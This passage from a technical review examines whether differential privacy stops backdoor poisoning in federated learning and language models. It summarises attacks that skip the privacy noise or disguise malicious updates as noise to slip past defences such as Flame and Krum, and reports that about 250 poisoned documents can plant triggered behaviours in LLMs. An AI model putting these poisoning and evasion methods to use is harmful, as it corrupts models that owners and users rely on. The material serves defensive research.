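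Whether differential privacy restrains such a participant depends on who adds the noise. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2022) compares two arrangements. With central privacy, the server clips each update, averages them and adds noise. This limits everyone, including the attacker, but participants have to trust the server with their unprotected updates. With local privacy, participants run DP-SGD on their own devices, so they don't have to trust the server, but an attacker who controls one of those devices can skip both the clipping and the noise.

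In their tests, central privacy protects a whole participant and local privacy protects a single record, so equal values of ε don't mean equal protection.

### Early results

The first results came from *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), which reports that a backdoor still worked under participant-level privacy when the attacker controlled 5% of the participants in a single round. Privacy settings strict enough to stop the backdoor also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task.

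Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) were more optimistic in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 participants in each round. The attacker wanted the model to read 7s written by certain people as 1s. One dishonest participant took part in every round, which corresponds to 3.3% of all participants. The attacker knew the server's limit on the length of an update.

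In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. Limiting the length to 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy. A limit of 5 was too loose to stop it, but adding a little noise helped. Sun and colleagues call this "weak" differential privacy because they chose the noise to stop attacks, not to protect data. They don't state an ε. Naseri and colleagues point out that the privacy loss accumulates over the rounds, so the total ε is too large to give reasonable privacy.

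Naseri and colleagues repeated the test with 2,400 participants, 24 in each round, one of whom was always dishonest. This attacker turned one corner pixel white and labelled the image 0. In the rows for local privacy, the attacker complies and adds the noise:

| Defence | ε | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 88% | 92% |
| Length limit of 5 | none | 37% | about 90% |
| Length limit of 3 | none | 7% | about 90% |
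| Length limit of 5, weak noise | very large | 16% | about 90% |
| Local privacy | 7.5 | 47% | 82% |
| Local privacy | 3 | 10% | 62% |
| Central privacy | 8 | 38% | 83% |
| Central privacy | 3 | 6% | 78% |

They conclude that both kinds of privacy defend better than Sun and colleagues' methods, but on these digits both outperformed only the looser clipping limit. Clipping at a limit of 3 with no noise defended practically as well as central privacy at ε = 3 and kept about 12 percentage points more accuracy, which supports the view that the protection comes from clipping.

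The results on CIFAR-10 are more favourable to differential privacy. The attacker wanted the model to label red cars as cats, and succeeded 90% of the time against an undefended model. A length limit of 10 reduced this to 26%, and central privacy at ε = 2.8 reduced it to 8%, with accuracy falling from 84% to 78%. Naseri and colleagues report only one length limit for this task, so a tighter one might have worked as well as central privacy.

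Text was harder to protect. In one test, a model learned to predict the next word from the comments of 51,548 Reddit users, and the attacker tried to make it complete three sentences about London with chosen endings. Central privacy at ε = 1.2 lowered the attack's success rates from 78–83% to 39–50%, and the model's accuracy from 19% to 16%. In another test, where a model classified the sentiment of tweets, central privacy at ε = 2.2 cut attack success from 95% to 15%, but accuracy fell from 80% to 55%, close to the 50% or so expected from guessing between the two labels.

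The protection again goes far beyond what group privacy guarantees. On the digits, one attacker in every round of 24 participants corresponds to about 100 dishonest participants out of 2,400. With central privacy at ε = 3, the group privacy exponent kε is therefore about 300.

### Attackers who leave out the noise

Naseri and colleagues also tested local privacy against attackers who skip the noise. All 100 participants took part in every round. When 30 of them were dishonest but added the noise, attack success on the digits fell from 97% to 35%, and accuracy fell from about 96% to 70%. When the dishonest participants skipped the noise, local privacy increased the attack's success.

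Their explanation is that privacy restricts the updates an honest participant can produce, so a participant who ignores the restriction has more influence on the average. Clipping and noise probably also contribute by weakening the honest updates that would otherwise correct the backdoor.

A similar problem affects simpler statistics. *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (2019) shows that people who tamper with the randomised messages they send can do far more damage than people who only lie about their data. Suppose a survey asks 10,000 people a yes-or-no question, and each person's phone reports the true answer with a probability of 55% and the opposite answer otherwise. This gives ε ≈ 0.2. Because each report is only slightly more likely to be true than false, the surveyor has to multiply the reports' deviation from a 50-50 split by ten to estimate the real share of yeses.

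If 100 people lie about their answers but let the phone randomise them, they can shift the estimate by at most one percentage point. If they skip the randomisation and always send "yes", they can shift it by 5.5 points, because the surveyor magnifies their messages along with everyone else's. With a stricter ε of 0.02, the phone sends the true answer only 50.5% of the time, and the same 100 people can shift the estimate by about 50 points if they skip the randomisation. Stricter privacy therefore gives people who skip it more influence over the estimate. Federated learning doesn't magnify updates like this, but more noise still weakens the honest contributions.

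### Attackers who hide in the noise

An attacker who skips the noise may be easier to spot. Many proposed defences have the server inspect the updates and discard suspicious ones, such as those that lie far from the rest or point in an unusual direction. In a June 2026 paper accepted for the 2027 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Li and colleagues tested six such defences together with local privacy.

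In Li and colleagues' main experiments, the server picked 30 of 120 participants in each round, and six of the 30 were dishonest. Half of each dishonest participant's data was poisoned, with a white square as the trigger on images. The attackers did not know which defence the server used. The experiments compared three attack strategies. In the first, the attackers comply with DP-SGD, and in the second they skip the noise. In the third, they coordinate their updates so that each one resembles an ordinary noisy update, but the combined effect is almost as strong as if they had added no noise.

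The following attack success rates are for MNIST at ε = 1:

| Server's defence | Attackers comply | Attackers skip the noise | Attackers coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| DeepSight | 83.5% | 13.3% | 99.3% |
| Flame | 65.2% | 12.8% | 99.9% |
| FLShield | 90.6% | 48.1% | 98.9% |
| MESAS | 71.2% | 96.0% | 99.5% |
| Krum | 41.9% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| FreqFed | 60.7% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

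The effect of the noise is clearest with DeepSight. When the attackers skipped the noise, it kept all of the honest updates and only 4% of the malicious ones, but when they added the noise, it kept every malicious update. The planted behaviour was weaker with the noise, but DeepSight did nothing to reduce it further.

Some defences still missed attackers who skipped the noise. Krum and FreqFed kept about 98% of the noise-free malicious updates and rejected more than half of the honest ones. Krum looks for updates that are far from the others, and six similar noise-free updates can look more normal than 24 honest updates scattered by noise. FLShield's figures mean little at this ε because accuracy with FLShield was between 11% and 35%.

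Noise hides an update because the noise is much longer than the gradient underneath. Each participant has about 500 images and clips the gradient from each image to a maximum length of 10, so the summed gradient can be at most 5,000 long. At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 450 in every coordinate, which makes a noise vector about 143,000 long in a model with 100,000 parameters. Even if two participants had identical gradients of the maximum length, the cosine similarity of their updates in one step would be only about 0.001, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Two unrelated random vectors with that many coordinates typically have a similarity further from zero, about 0.003 in either direction. Li and colleagues measured the similarities between real updates and found that, under privacy noise, they all clustered near zero for both honest and malicious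 pairs.

Across four datasets and the six defences, the coordinated attack succeeded 90.3% of the time on average, compared with 57.5% for attackers who complied and 51.9% for those who skipped the noise. Success rates for the latter two groups varied widely between defences, with standard deviations of 39 and 47 percentage points. *Exploiting Gaussian Noise Variance for Dynamic Differential Poisoning in Federated Learning* (2025) also reports that attackers can disguise malicious updates as privacy noise.

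### The effect of the privacy budget

On MNIST with no other defence, tightening the privacy budget from ε = 5 to ε = 1 cut the success rate of attackers who complied from 97% to 77%. The coordinated attack's success rate stayed above 99% at both settings.

A looser privacy budget gave the coordinated attackers less noise to hide in. At ε = 5, their attack succeeded almost every time against Krum, Flame and FreqFed on MNIST. At ε = 10, it succeeded 14.4%, 11.2% and 10.9% of the time, respectively. This is the best evidence that privacy noise can help an attacker, because only the amount of noise changed.

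For Krum and FreqFed, the improvement is of no practical use, since an attacker at ε = 10 could skip the noise and succeed almost every time. Flame, however, kept the success rate of all three strategies below 14% at ε = 10, with accuracy of about 90%, so an owner who relied on it would have been safer with the weaker privacy guarantee. On the tweets, the coordinated attack beat Flame at every ε tested.

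At the other extreme, ε = 0.5 made the models too inaccurate to be useful, with or without a backdoor. Accuracy under the coordinated attack was at most 22% on MNIST and 13% on CIFAR-10.

### How much the results prove

Some of the main results also come from models with poor accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was between about 20% and 36% in the runs for which Li and colleagues give figures, even though they raised ε to 20 to preserve it. On the tweets it was between about 53% and 66%, with only two labels to choose from. These models are too inaccurate to deploy, so an attack success rate near 100% on them is weak evidence about how the attack would perform on a model that works. The MNIST results are more convincing because accuracy at ε = 5 was usually around 90%, but MNIST is the easiest of the four tasks.

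The attack also needs a fairly large share of dishonest participants. When two of the 30 participants in each round were dishonest, instead of six, the coordinated attack on MNIST at ε = 5 succeeded only 3.9% of the time against MESAS, though it reached 83.1% against Flame. When the server chose participants at random and 5% of them were dishonest, success on MNIST at ε = 1 ranged from 21% to 72%, depending on the defence. With 10% dishonest, it ranged from 81% to 98%.

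Sun and colleagues note that a realistic system for mobile phones might have ten million participants or more. An attacker would need half a million phones to control 5% of a system with ten million. In a network of 20 hospitals, one dishonest hospital would be 5% of the participants, although the coordinated attack needs at least two participants in the same round.

These defences also fail for reasons other than privacy noise. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks on federated learning, found that no defence based on robust averaging reliably stopped attacks optimised against the model. It also found that Krum works against attackers who return in many rounds but fails against a single oversized attack.

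None of this contradicts the theorem of Ma and colleagues, because the theorem assumes a private procedure that participants violate when they skip or replace the noise. Even for the attackers who followed the procedure, the theorem guarantees almost nothing. With 24 dishonest participants holding about 250 poisoned images each, k is about 6,000, so kε is about 30,000 at ε = 5.

Adding differential privacy to a federated learning system that already inspects its updates could make it less safe. If clients add the noise locally, inspection may stop working, and attackers can skip the noise.

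### What a server can do about it

Li and colleagues tried several countermeasures, all of which had serious drawbacks. Having the server discard some updates at random to disrupt the coordination reduced accuracy more than it reduced the attack. A strict deadline might work, because coordinating takes time. They estimate that an honest participant needs about 5.9 seconds for a CIFAR-10 round and a coordinating one about 6.7, so a cut-off at around six seconds could separate them if every participant had the same hardware and connection. In practice, it would exclude honest people with slow devices.

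The server can also add noise on top of the local noise. On MNIST, enough server noise cut the coordinated attack's success rate from 99.9% to 42.5%, but accuracy fell from 88.2% to 11.2%, roughly the level of guessing. Honest updates are degraded more than malicious ones because they carry both local and server noise.

Central privacy without local noise avoids this problem because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, their attack would have no participants' noise to imitate. The server would also clip every update, however the attacker made it. A guarantee for whole participants would hold against these attackers too, but with 24 of them it would be very weak unless ε were around 0.04 or less.

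The obstacle is that every participant would have to trust the server with their unprotected update. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates, would hide individual updates from the server, but the server then couldn't inspect or clip them. Participants could instead prove cryptographically that their updates are within the length limit. In 2019, Sun and colleagues described doing this efficiently as an open research problem.

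## Whether a planted behaviour is memorised or learned as a pattern

Outside federated learning, the attacker usually only supplies data and can't bypass the private training procedure. The informal argument for private training is that the model should not retain a planted behaviour, just as it should not retain other rare records. This argument holds only if the model stores a planted behaviour in the same way as a rare record.

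### Measuring memorisation

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines memorisation by the effect of leaving an example out. Let S be the training set and h the trained model. For example i, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ,

mem(i) = P[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, training on S] − P[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, training on S without example i].

Suppose a photograph of a cat is mislabelled "truck". If 90% of training runs that include the photograph produce a model that labels it a truck, and 1% of runs without it do, its memorisation score is 0.89. A correctly labelled photograph of a typical cat scores close to zero, because the model can learn its label from the other cat photographs in the data. Feldman counts a label as memorised when the score exceeds a fixed value such as 0.5.

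Differential privacy limits this score to at most e^ε − 1 + δ, according to Feldman. This limit is about 0.11 at ε = 0.1 but above 1 at ε = 1. Applying the privacy inequality to wrong predictions as well as right ones gives a tighter limit of (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) when δ = 0. The tighter limit is 0.46 at ε = 1 and reaches 0.5 at ε ≈ 1.1, so any smaller ε rules out memorisation by Feldman's standard. At ε = 8 the limit is 0.999, which rules out almost nothing.

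### Planted secrets

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) tested memorisation in language models by planting "canaries" in the training data. These were sentences with a random part, such as "The random number is 281265017". Nothing else in the data helps to predict the digits, so a model that assigns them a high probability must have learned them from the canary.

To measure this, the researchers rank every possible version of the canary by the probability the model assigns to it. Exposure is the base-2 logarithm of the number of versions minus the base-2 logarithm of the canary's rank. A nine-digit number that ranks first among a billion has an exposure of about 30, and one halfway down the list has an exposure of 1.

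In one test, researchers added a single sentence containing a made-up social security number to five megabytes of financial news, then trained a small model to predict the next character in the text. Given the first few digits of the number, the model completed the rest, even though its roughly 600,000 parameters were too few to store the whole dataset. Common remedies for overfitting, such as penalising large parameters or randomly switching off parts of the network during training, did not stop models from memorising planted sequences of this kind, known as canaries.

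Private training did. The researchers inserted one canary and trained the same kind of model with DP-SGD at several noise levels:

| Training | ε | Test loss | Estimated exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, RMSProp | none | 1.17 | 31.0 |
| Ordinary, plain gradient descent | none | 1.86 | 9.5 |
| Private, RMSProp | 10⁹ | 1.26 | 2.8 |
| Private, RMSProp | 89 | 1.34 | 2.1 |
| Private, RMSProp | 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
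| Private, RMSProp | 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 |

"The Secret Sharer" could extract the canary only from the model trained with ordinary RMSProp. A guarantee with ε = 10⁹ is too weak to be meaningful, yet training at that setting cut the canary's exposure from 31.0 to 2.8 and raised the test loss by only 8%. Clipping and a tiny amount of noise can apparently explain this result, which the guarantee can't. The same is true of the backdoors that DP-SGD stopped at ε = 2.

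This is good evidence about a secret that appears once, but a backdoor is harder to stop, partly because its success rate can start much higher. A model that has never seen a random nine-digit number has about a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing it, and training on one copy at ε = 8 can raise that chance to at most about three in a million. A backdoor in a ten-class image classifier may start from a success rate of several per cent, and at ε = 8 a single example could in theory raise it to almost 100%.

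The other reason is repetition. Xiao, Yang and Suh (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through Data-Specific Indistinguishability*, fine-tuned language models on Wikipedia text with up to ten copies of the sentence "the wizard's secret code is 572869". Their method is a relative of DP-SGD with a narrower guarantee. It compares the trained model only with the models that would result from leaving out one of the actual training sequences, and not with every imaginable neighbour. The exposure figures for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, rise with the number of copies:

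| Copies of the secret | No noise | ε = 6 | ε = 4 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 11.5 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 16.0 | 8.9 | 3.8 | 2.4 |

With ten copies, the secret is still clearly detectable despite the noise at ε = 6. The audit of privately fine-tuned models recovered no planted string even after 50 repetitions. Both results can hold because exposure can rise when a secret becomes more likely, even if it is still too unlikely for the model to recite. The two studies also used different training methods.

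### A repeated trigger

In Razmi and colleagues' tests, the attacker poisoned 500 images with the same patch and the same false label. If the owner had left one of them out of training, the other 499 would still have taught the model to link the patch to that label, and the model would almost certainly still have given the missing image the false label. Each poisoned image therefore has a memorisation score near zero. A model can have a backdoor that works every time without having memorised any of the examples that planted it, so a cap on memorisation does not rule out backdoors.

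Private training can still raise the number of repetitions a trigger needs to work. In the film-review experiment by Waheed and colleagues, ε = 8 seems to have raised it by a factor of between ten and a hundred. An attacker who can supply that many times more sentences can plant the backdoor despite the private training.

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, explain that a model needs spare capacity to learn such a pattern without getting worse at its ordinary task. Take a linear classifier for handwritten digits, in which each pixel has a weight. If a corner pixel is black, with value 0, in every clean image, its weight can take any value without affecting the results on those images. If an attacker adds images with that pixel turned white and a false label, training can set the weight to fit them without changing how the model classifies clean digits.

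They measure this spare room by memorization capacity, the largest number of separate regions outside the normal data to which the available models could give any combination of labels while still labelling normal data correctly. They prove that, within their framework, a backdoor is possible if and only if the capacity for the attacker's permitted triggers is at least one. A capacity of k allows k different backdoors at once.

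For linear classifiers, if inputs have d dimensions but normal data occupies only s of them, the capacity is at least d − s. If d is much larger than s, even a random pattern makes a good trigger with high probability, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the normal data looks like. The capacity is zero for linear classifiers through the origin when the data fills a whole convex region, because every direction then affects some normal input. The images or text that large neural networks work with cover only a tiny part of the possible inputs, so these networks presumably have plenty of spare capacity, though Manoj and Blum don't prove this.

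Memorization capacity measures what a model can learn on top of its task. Manoj and Blum point out that this differs from memorisation in Feldman's sense. Work in Feldman's tradition is about whether the task itself requires a model to remember rare examples. In the digit example, the model uses its spare capacity to learn a rule that applies to any image with a white corner.

In their theorem, the number of poisoned examples that is enough to plant a backdoor depends on the complexity of the model class and on how reliable the attacker wants the backdoor to be, but not on the number of clean examples. Adding clean data therefore doesn't remove the backdoor, even as the poisoned share shrinks towards zero. Ma and colleagues' privacy bound also depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share.

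The theorem assumes a learner that fits its training data as closely as it can. DP-SGD is designed not to, so we can't use the theorem to work out how many examples would defeat private training. Manoj and Blum also show that requiring a wide margin between the classes can help. If the trigger moves an input by no more than that margin, the learner can't fit a training set with enough poison in it, and the owner can tell from this failure that something is wrong.

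### Telling a trigger from a natural feature

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that nobody can, in general, recognise a trigger as foreign and remove it. Without assumptions about how the training data is structured, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs in the data naturally. For instance, if every photograph with a certain watermark shows a horse, the watermark might come from an attacker or from an agency that specialises in horses, and nobody can tell which from the images alone.

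Defences therefore rely on assumptions, which are often unstated. Many treat poisoned examples as outliers, as Du and colleagues did. Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. From this they derive a detection method with theoretical guarantees, and they report that it works in practice.

Both assumptions can hold, at different stages of training. A patched image with a false label is an outlier until the model learns the patch, after which it becomes an easy example. Private training delayed this change in Razmi and colleagues' experiments, which gives an owner more time to look for the poisoned images while they are still outliers.

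Manoj and Blum prove that, when the learner knows which kinds of trigger are possible, learning a model robust to backdoors is nearly equivalent, in the amount of data required, to filtering out enough of the poisoned examples. If private training produced a robust model in their setting, the owner could use it to find poisoned examples.

### Small honest groups

The differential privacy inequality limits the effect of any k examples, whatever the intentions of the people who supplied them. It therefore applies equally to k poisoned examples and to k honest examples from a small group of people.

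Suppose a company trains a classifier to judge whether reviews are positive. Twenty honest training reviews come from speakers of a dialect in which "wicked" is high praise, and an attacker adds 20 hostile reviews that contain the string "cf" and carry the label "positive". Trained without the honest 20, the model classifies 10% of the dialect reviews correctly. Trained without the attacker's 20, it labels 10% of hostile reviews containing "cf" as positive. Let δ = 0.

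With ε = 0.05, kε is 1, and the attacker's 20 reviews can raise the backdoor's success rate to at most 27%. The same limit applies to how far the 20 honest reviews can raise accuracy on the dialect. If the company relaxes ε to 0.2, both limits rise to about 98%, and the model may then be able to learn both the dialect and the backdoor. No choice of ε limits the backdoor tightly and the dialect loosely, because the inequality contains only k, ε and the starting rate.

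The best reply in favour of private training is that the starting rates will often differ, because most small groups have a lot in common with everyone else. Suppose the model already understands 60% of the dialect reviews without any dialect training data, while an arbitrary trigger works 1% of the time. With kε = 0.5, the honest reviews can raise accuracy on the dialect to 76%, while the attacker can't raise the trigger's success rate above 1.7%. Private training can therefore favour honest minorities over attackers when the minority's examples mostly agree with the rest of the data. It gives no such advantage to a group whose examples contradict the majority, as when "wicked" means good.

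Feldman's theory explains why the problem is hard even with a single example. It treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as birds of different species photographed from different angles. In realistic data, a few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so some appear only once in a training set of n examples. Learning the label of such an example helps with future inputs of the same kind if its subpopulation has a frequency of around 1/n, but is useless if the example is an outlier that will never recur.

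The learner can't tell which from one example, so the most accurate strategy is to memorise both. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, draws the same conclusion about bad data, because a mislabelled example is statistically indistinguishable during training from a useful example of a rare subpopulation. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports that later experiments on images and language tasks support Feldman's theory.

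Avoiding memorisation can substantially reduce accuracy. In one of Feldman's calculations, there are 50,000 possible subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, and each subpopulation's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their subpopulations. With ten classes, the best possible learner has an error rate of about 15%, and a learner that fails to fit those lone examples has an error rate about seven percentage points higher.

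A further calculation shows who bears the cost. It assumes ten classes and a learner whose memorisation scores can't exceed 0.5, which costs as much accuracy as label privacy at ε ≈ 1.8:

| Training examples | Subpopulations | Lowest possible error | Added error from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 50,000 | 25,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

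If the groups in the first two rows share one model, the smaller group loses more than twice as much accuracy as the larger one, although their data is equally varied. A group with more varied data also loses about twice as much as a group of the same size with less varied data. These figures come from a simplified model of learning in which a learner cannot guess a subpopulation's label without seeing it, so real losses could be smaller. But Feldman notes that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov observed such unequal losses in models trained with differential privacy, and that the error rose most on atypical examples.

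Feldman suggests giving different groups different privacy budgets to even out the losses, if the gain in accuracy justifies the extra privacy risk. As a defence against poisoning, this would give an attacker an obvious reason to imitate the group with the largest budget. If the company gave dialect speakers ε = 0.2 and everyone else ε = 0.05, the attacker would write in dialect. The scheme works only if the company can check who belongs to the group, which requires information about contributors that differential privacy doesn't use.

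### Naming the suspects in advance

Xiao and colleagues use information of this kind. Their method requires the owner to list in advance the parts of the data whose influence needs limiting. For backdoors, each part is the data from one source. With m sources, the owner considers m reference datasets, each leaving out one source. If exactly one source is malicious, one of these datasets is clean, and the owner doesn't have to know which.

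In each round of training, the owner computes the model's update from all the data, then again without each of the m sources in turn. The m differences measure how far, and in which direction, each source moves the model. The owner uses an optimisation step to find the smallest Gaussian noise that hides all the differences to the required degree, and adds it to the update. The finished model is statistically close to the one that the same noisy procedure would have produced without the malicious source.

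The noise is smaller because it only has to cover the directions in which leaving out a source changes the model, whereas DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter. In a model with a million parameters, noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each has a total length of about 1,000. With 20 sources, the same noise in 20 directions has a length of about 4.5. Xiao and colleagues also trained an image network with 2.6 million parameters on CIFAR-10 from scratch, treating each image as a separate suspect. The network reached 87.1% accuracy at ε = 8, compared with 79.5% for a leading DP-SGD result at the same nominal ε.

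The two guarantees are not equivalent. This method's guarantee is aimed at particular suspects, and the method generally doesn't satisfy differential privacy, because the noise depends on the data and can itself reveal something about it.

For backdoors, Xiao and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 equally among 10, 20, 40 or 80 sources, one of which poisoned its images. With ten sources, the attacker controlled 5,000 images, and the guarantee counted all of them as one change. The blended attack mixes a faint trigger into the whole picture, and the low-frequency attack uses a trigger without sharp edges. The table gives attack success rates for targeted noise at ε = 4 and for ordinary noise, which the researchers adjusted until clean accuracy was the same:

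| Sources | Low-frequency, targeted noise | Low-frequency, ordinary noise | Blended, targeted noise | Blended, ordinary noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0% | 20.2% | 0.1% | 9.8% |
| 20 | 5.3% | 11.5% | 1.1% | 2.4% |
| 40 | 6.6% | 7.2% | 12.3% | 5.1% |
| 80 | 6.1% | 7.7% | 4.7% | 3.6% |

Targeted noise clearly did better than ordinary noise with ten sources, but accuracy was only 65.5% under the low-frequency attack and 57.5% under the blended one. With 40 or 80 sources, accuracy was about 74%, and ordinary noise stopped the blended attack more often. At ε = 8, where accuracy was between 74% and 80%, targeted noise had the lower attack success rate in five of eight comparisons. Averaged over both settings, the attack success rate with targeted noise was lower for the low-frequency attack (7.2% versus 13.0% with ordinary noise) and slightly higher for the blended one (6.5% versus 6.0%).

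The improvement is much larger in the guarantee the owner can prove. For the same accuracy as targeted noise at ε = 4, ordinary noise gave guarantees between ε = 114 and ε = 575, which are meaningless. Even ε = 4 is a modest guarantee. If a trigger works 1% of the time on a model trained without the malicious source, the guarantee allows it to work about 55% of the time on the finished model. The measured rates are far lower, but noise may not be the only reason, because the training procedure also shortened any source's gradient that was longer than the median and adjusted those that pointed too far from the average direction.

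The method has the same problem with intent, in a milder form. A hospital that treats a rare disease may change the model as much, and in as unusual a direction, as an attacker would, and the noise hides both contributions. But the owner can set a separate limit for each source, giving a trusted hospital more influence than an anonymous contributor. The owner has to decide which sources to trust, because the mathematics doesn't determine this.

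An attacker can also spread the poison over several sources, for instance by using several accounts. If two of 20 sources are malicious, every dataset that leaves out only one source still contains poison. The owner could leave out every pair, which requires 190 reference datasets instead of 20, or every group of three, which requires 1,140. The researchers estimate the extra computation for m single sources at about m², so large numbers of references soon become impractical.

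## Language models and poison that enters outside private training

An attacker who spreads poison over many accounts still has to produce enough of it to affect the model. For a language model, that can take as few as a few hundred documents, and the number hardly changes as the model and its training data grow.

### How many documents a backdoor needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The standard runs used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a computing budget, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They trained 72 models in total, using three random seeds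 per setting and some variations in the amount of data.

The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger string. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers compared the perplexity of a model's output, a measure of how hard the text is to predict, with and without the trigger. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were too few. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

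The result also held for other behaviours and other stages of training. In one test, the researchers taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. Poison made up between 0.1% and 5% of the data, but success depended almost entirely on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In another test, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

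The figure of 250 documents comes from one simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviours need more poison. They didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the safety training that developers usually apply afterwards. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. But a determined attacker could probably supply far more than 250 documents. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that one attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the Wikipedia text that developers collect.

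### What a privacy budget of 2 permits

Group privacy's limit on an attacker also depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, so we can compare the two numbers directly. *VaultGemma* provides a real training guarantee for this comparison, with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, where the unit of privacy is one sequence of 1,024 tokens.

If an attacker put 250 poisoned sequences into VaultGemma's training data, the guarantee would allow the probability of any outcome to grow by a factor of e^(250 × 2) = e^500, or about 10²¹⁷. A backdoor that would appear in only one clean training run in 10²⁰⁰ could then appear in every poisoned run without violating the bound. Limiting the factor to e for 250 sequences would require an ε of 0.004, 500 times smaller than VaultGemma's.

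This calculation favours the defender because it assumes that each poisoned document fits in one sequence. The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' study averaged 1,680 tokens. VaultGemma's developers packed documents into fixed-length sequences, which can split a long document across several. If the cuts fall at random, a 1,680-token document spans about 2.6 sequences, so 250 documents change about 660 sequences. The developers also sampled some documents up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit.

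| How the 250 documents enter the data | Changed sequences | Permitted factor at ε = 2 | ε needed for a factor of e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each fits in one sequence | 250 | e^500 | 0.004 |
| Random cuts split them | about 660 | e^1,320 | 0.0015 |
| Split, and repeated seven times | about 4,600 | e^9,200 | 0.0002 |

Repetition may also reduce the number of documents an attacker has to plant. If a source is repeated seven times, 36 documents placed there yield more than 250 copies, although identical copies probably affect a model less than 250 different documents would. Packing could cause a further problem if a developer joins all the documents end to end and cuts every 1,024 tokens, because inserting one document moves every later cut and could change a very large number of sequences. Overwriting text with poison of the same length doesn't move the cuts.

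More precise privacy accounting wouldn't make the guarantee protect against 250 poisoned sequences. VaultGemma's developers ran 100,000 training steps, each on a random batch of about 518,000 sequences. The 13 trillion training tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, so each sequence was used about four times, and 250 poisoned ones would be used about 1,020 times. In the worst case, their gradients all have the maximum length C after clipping and point in the same direction, so they add up to 1,020C. The noise in that direction has a standard deviation of 0.614C per step, or about 194C over the whole run. The poison can then shift the outcome by about five standard deviations, enough to raise an attack's success rate from 1% to over 99%.

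The same estimate roughly indicates how much noise a useful guarantee would need. To keep 250 sequences from raising a 1% success rate above 2.7%, the shift has to stay below about 0.4 standard deviations. With the same batches and number of steps, that would take about 13 times as much noise. If the documents are split and k is 660, it would take about 34 times as much.

None of this shows that 250 documents would plant a backdoor in VaultGemma. The worst case assumes that the poisoned gradients keep the same direction and full length throughout training, but real ones change direction as the model changes and shrink as it learns the behaviour. The exponent kε is also a poor predictor of the outcome. DP-SGD defended against backdoors even when the exponent was above 500 in tests by Razmi and colleagues and by Waheed and colleagues.

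### What private pretraining already costs

VaultGemma already has a substantial loss of ability, and any extra noise would be added to that. The table compares it with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of similar size, and GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, HellaSwag involves choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, and TriviaQA tests general knowledge. The last two rows come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), which uses FactScore to measure the share of factual claims in a model's writing that are correct.

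| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| FactScore, texts about AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |
| FactScore, texts about science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

VaultGemma's developers say that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. Privacy may not explain the whole gap with Gemma 3, because VaultGemma uses Gemma 2's older architecture and training recipe. But a meaningful bound against 250 poisoned documents would require many times more noise, and VaultGemma already answers fewer than a third as many trivia questions as its ordinary counterpart.

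### Tests on language models

No one appears to have published a test of private pretraining against a language-model backdoor. VaultGemma's developers tested for memorisation instead. They took about a million samples of training text, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no matches, even allowing for small differences, while every ordinary Gemma model they compared had memorised some text.

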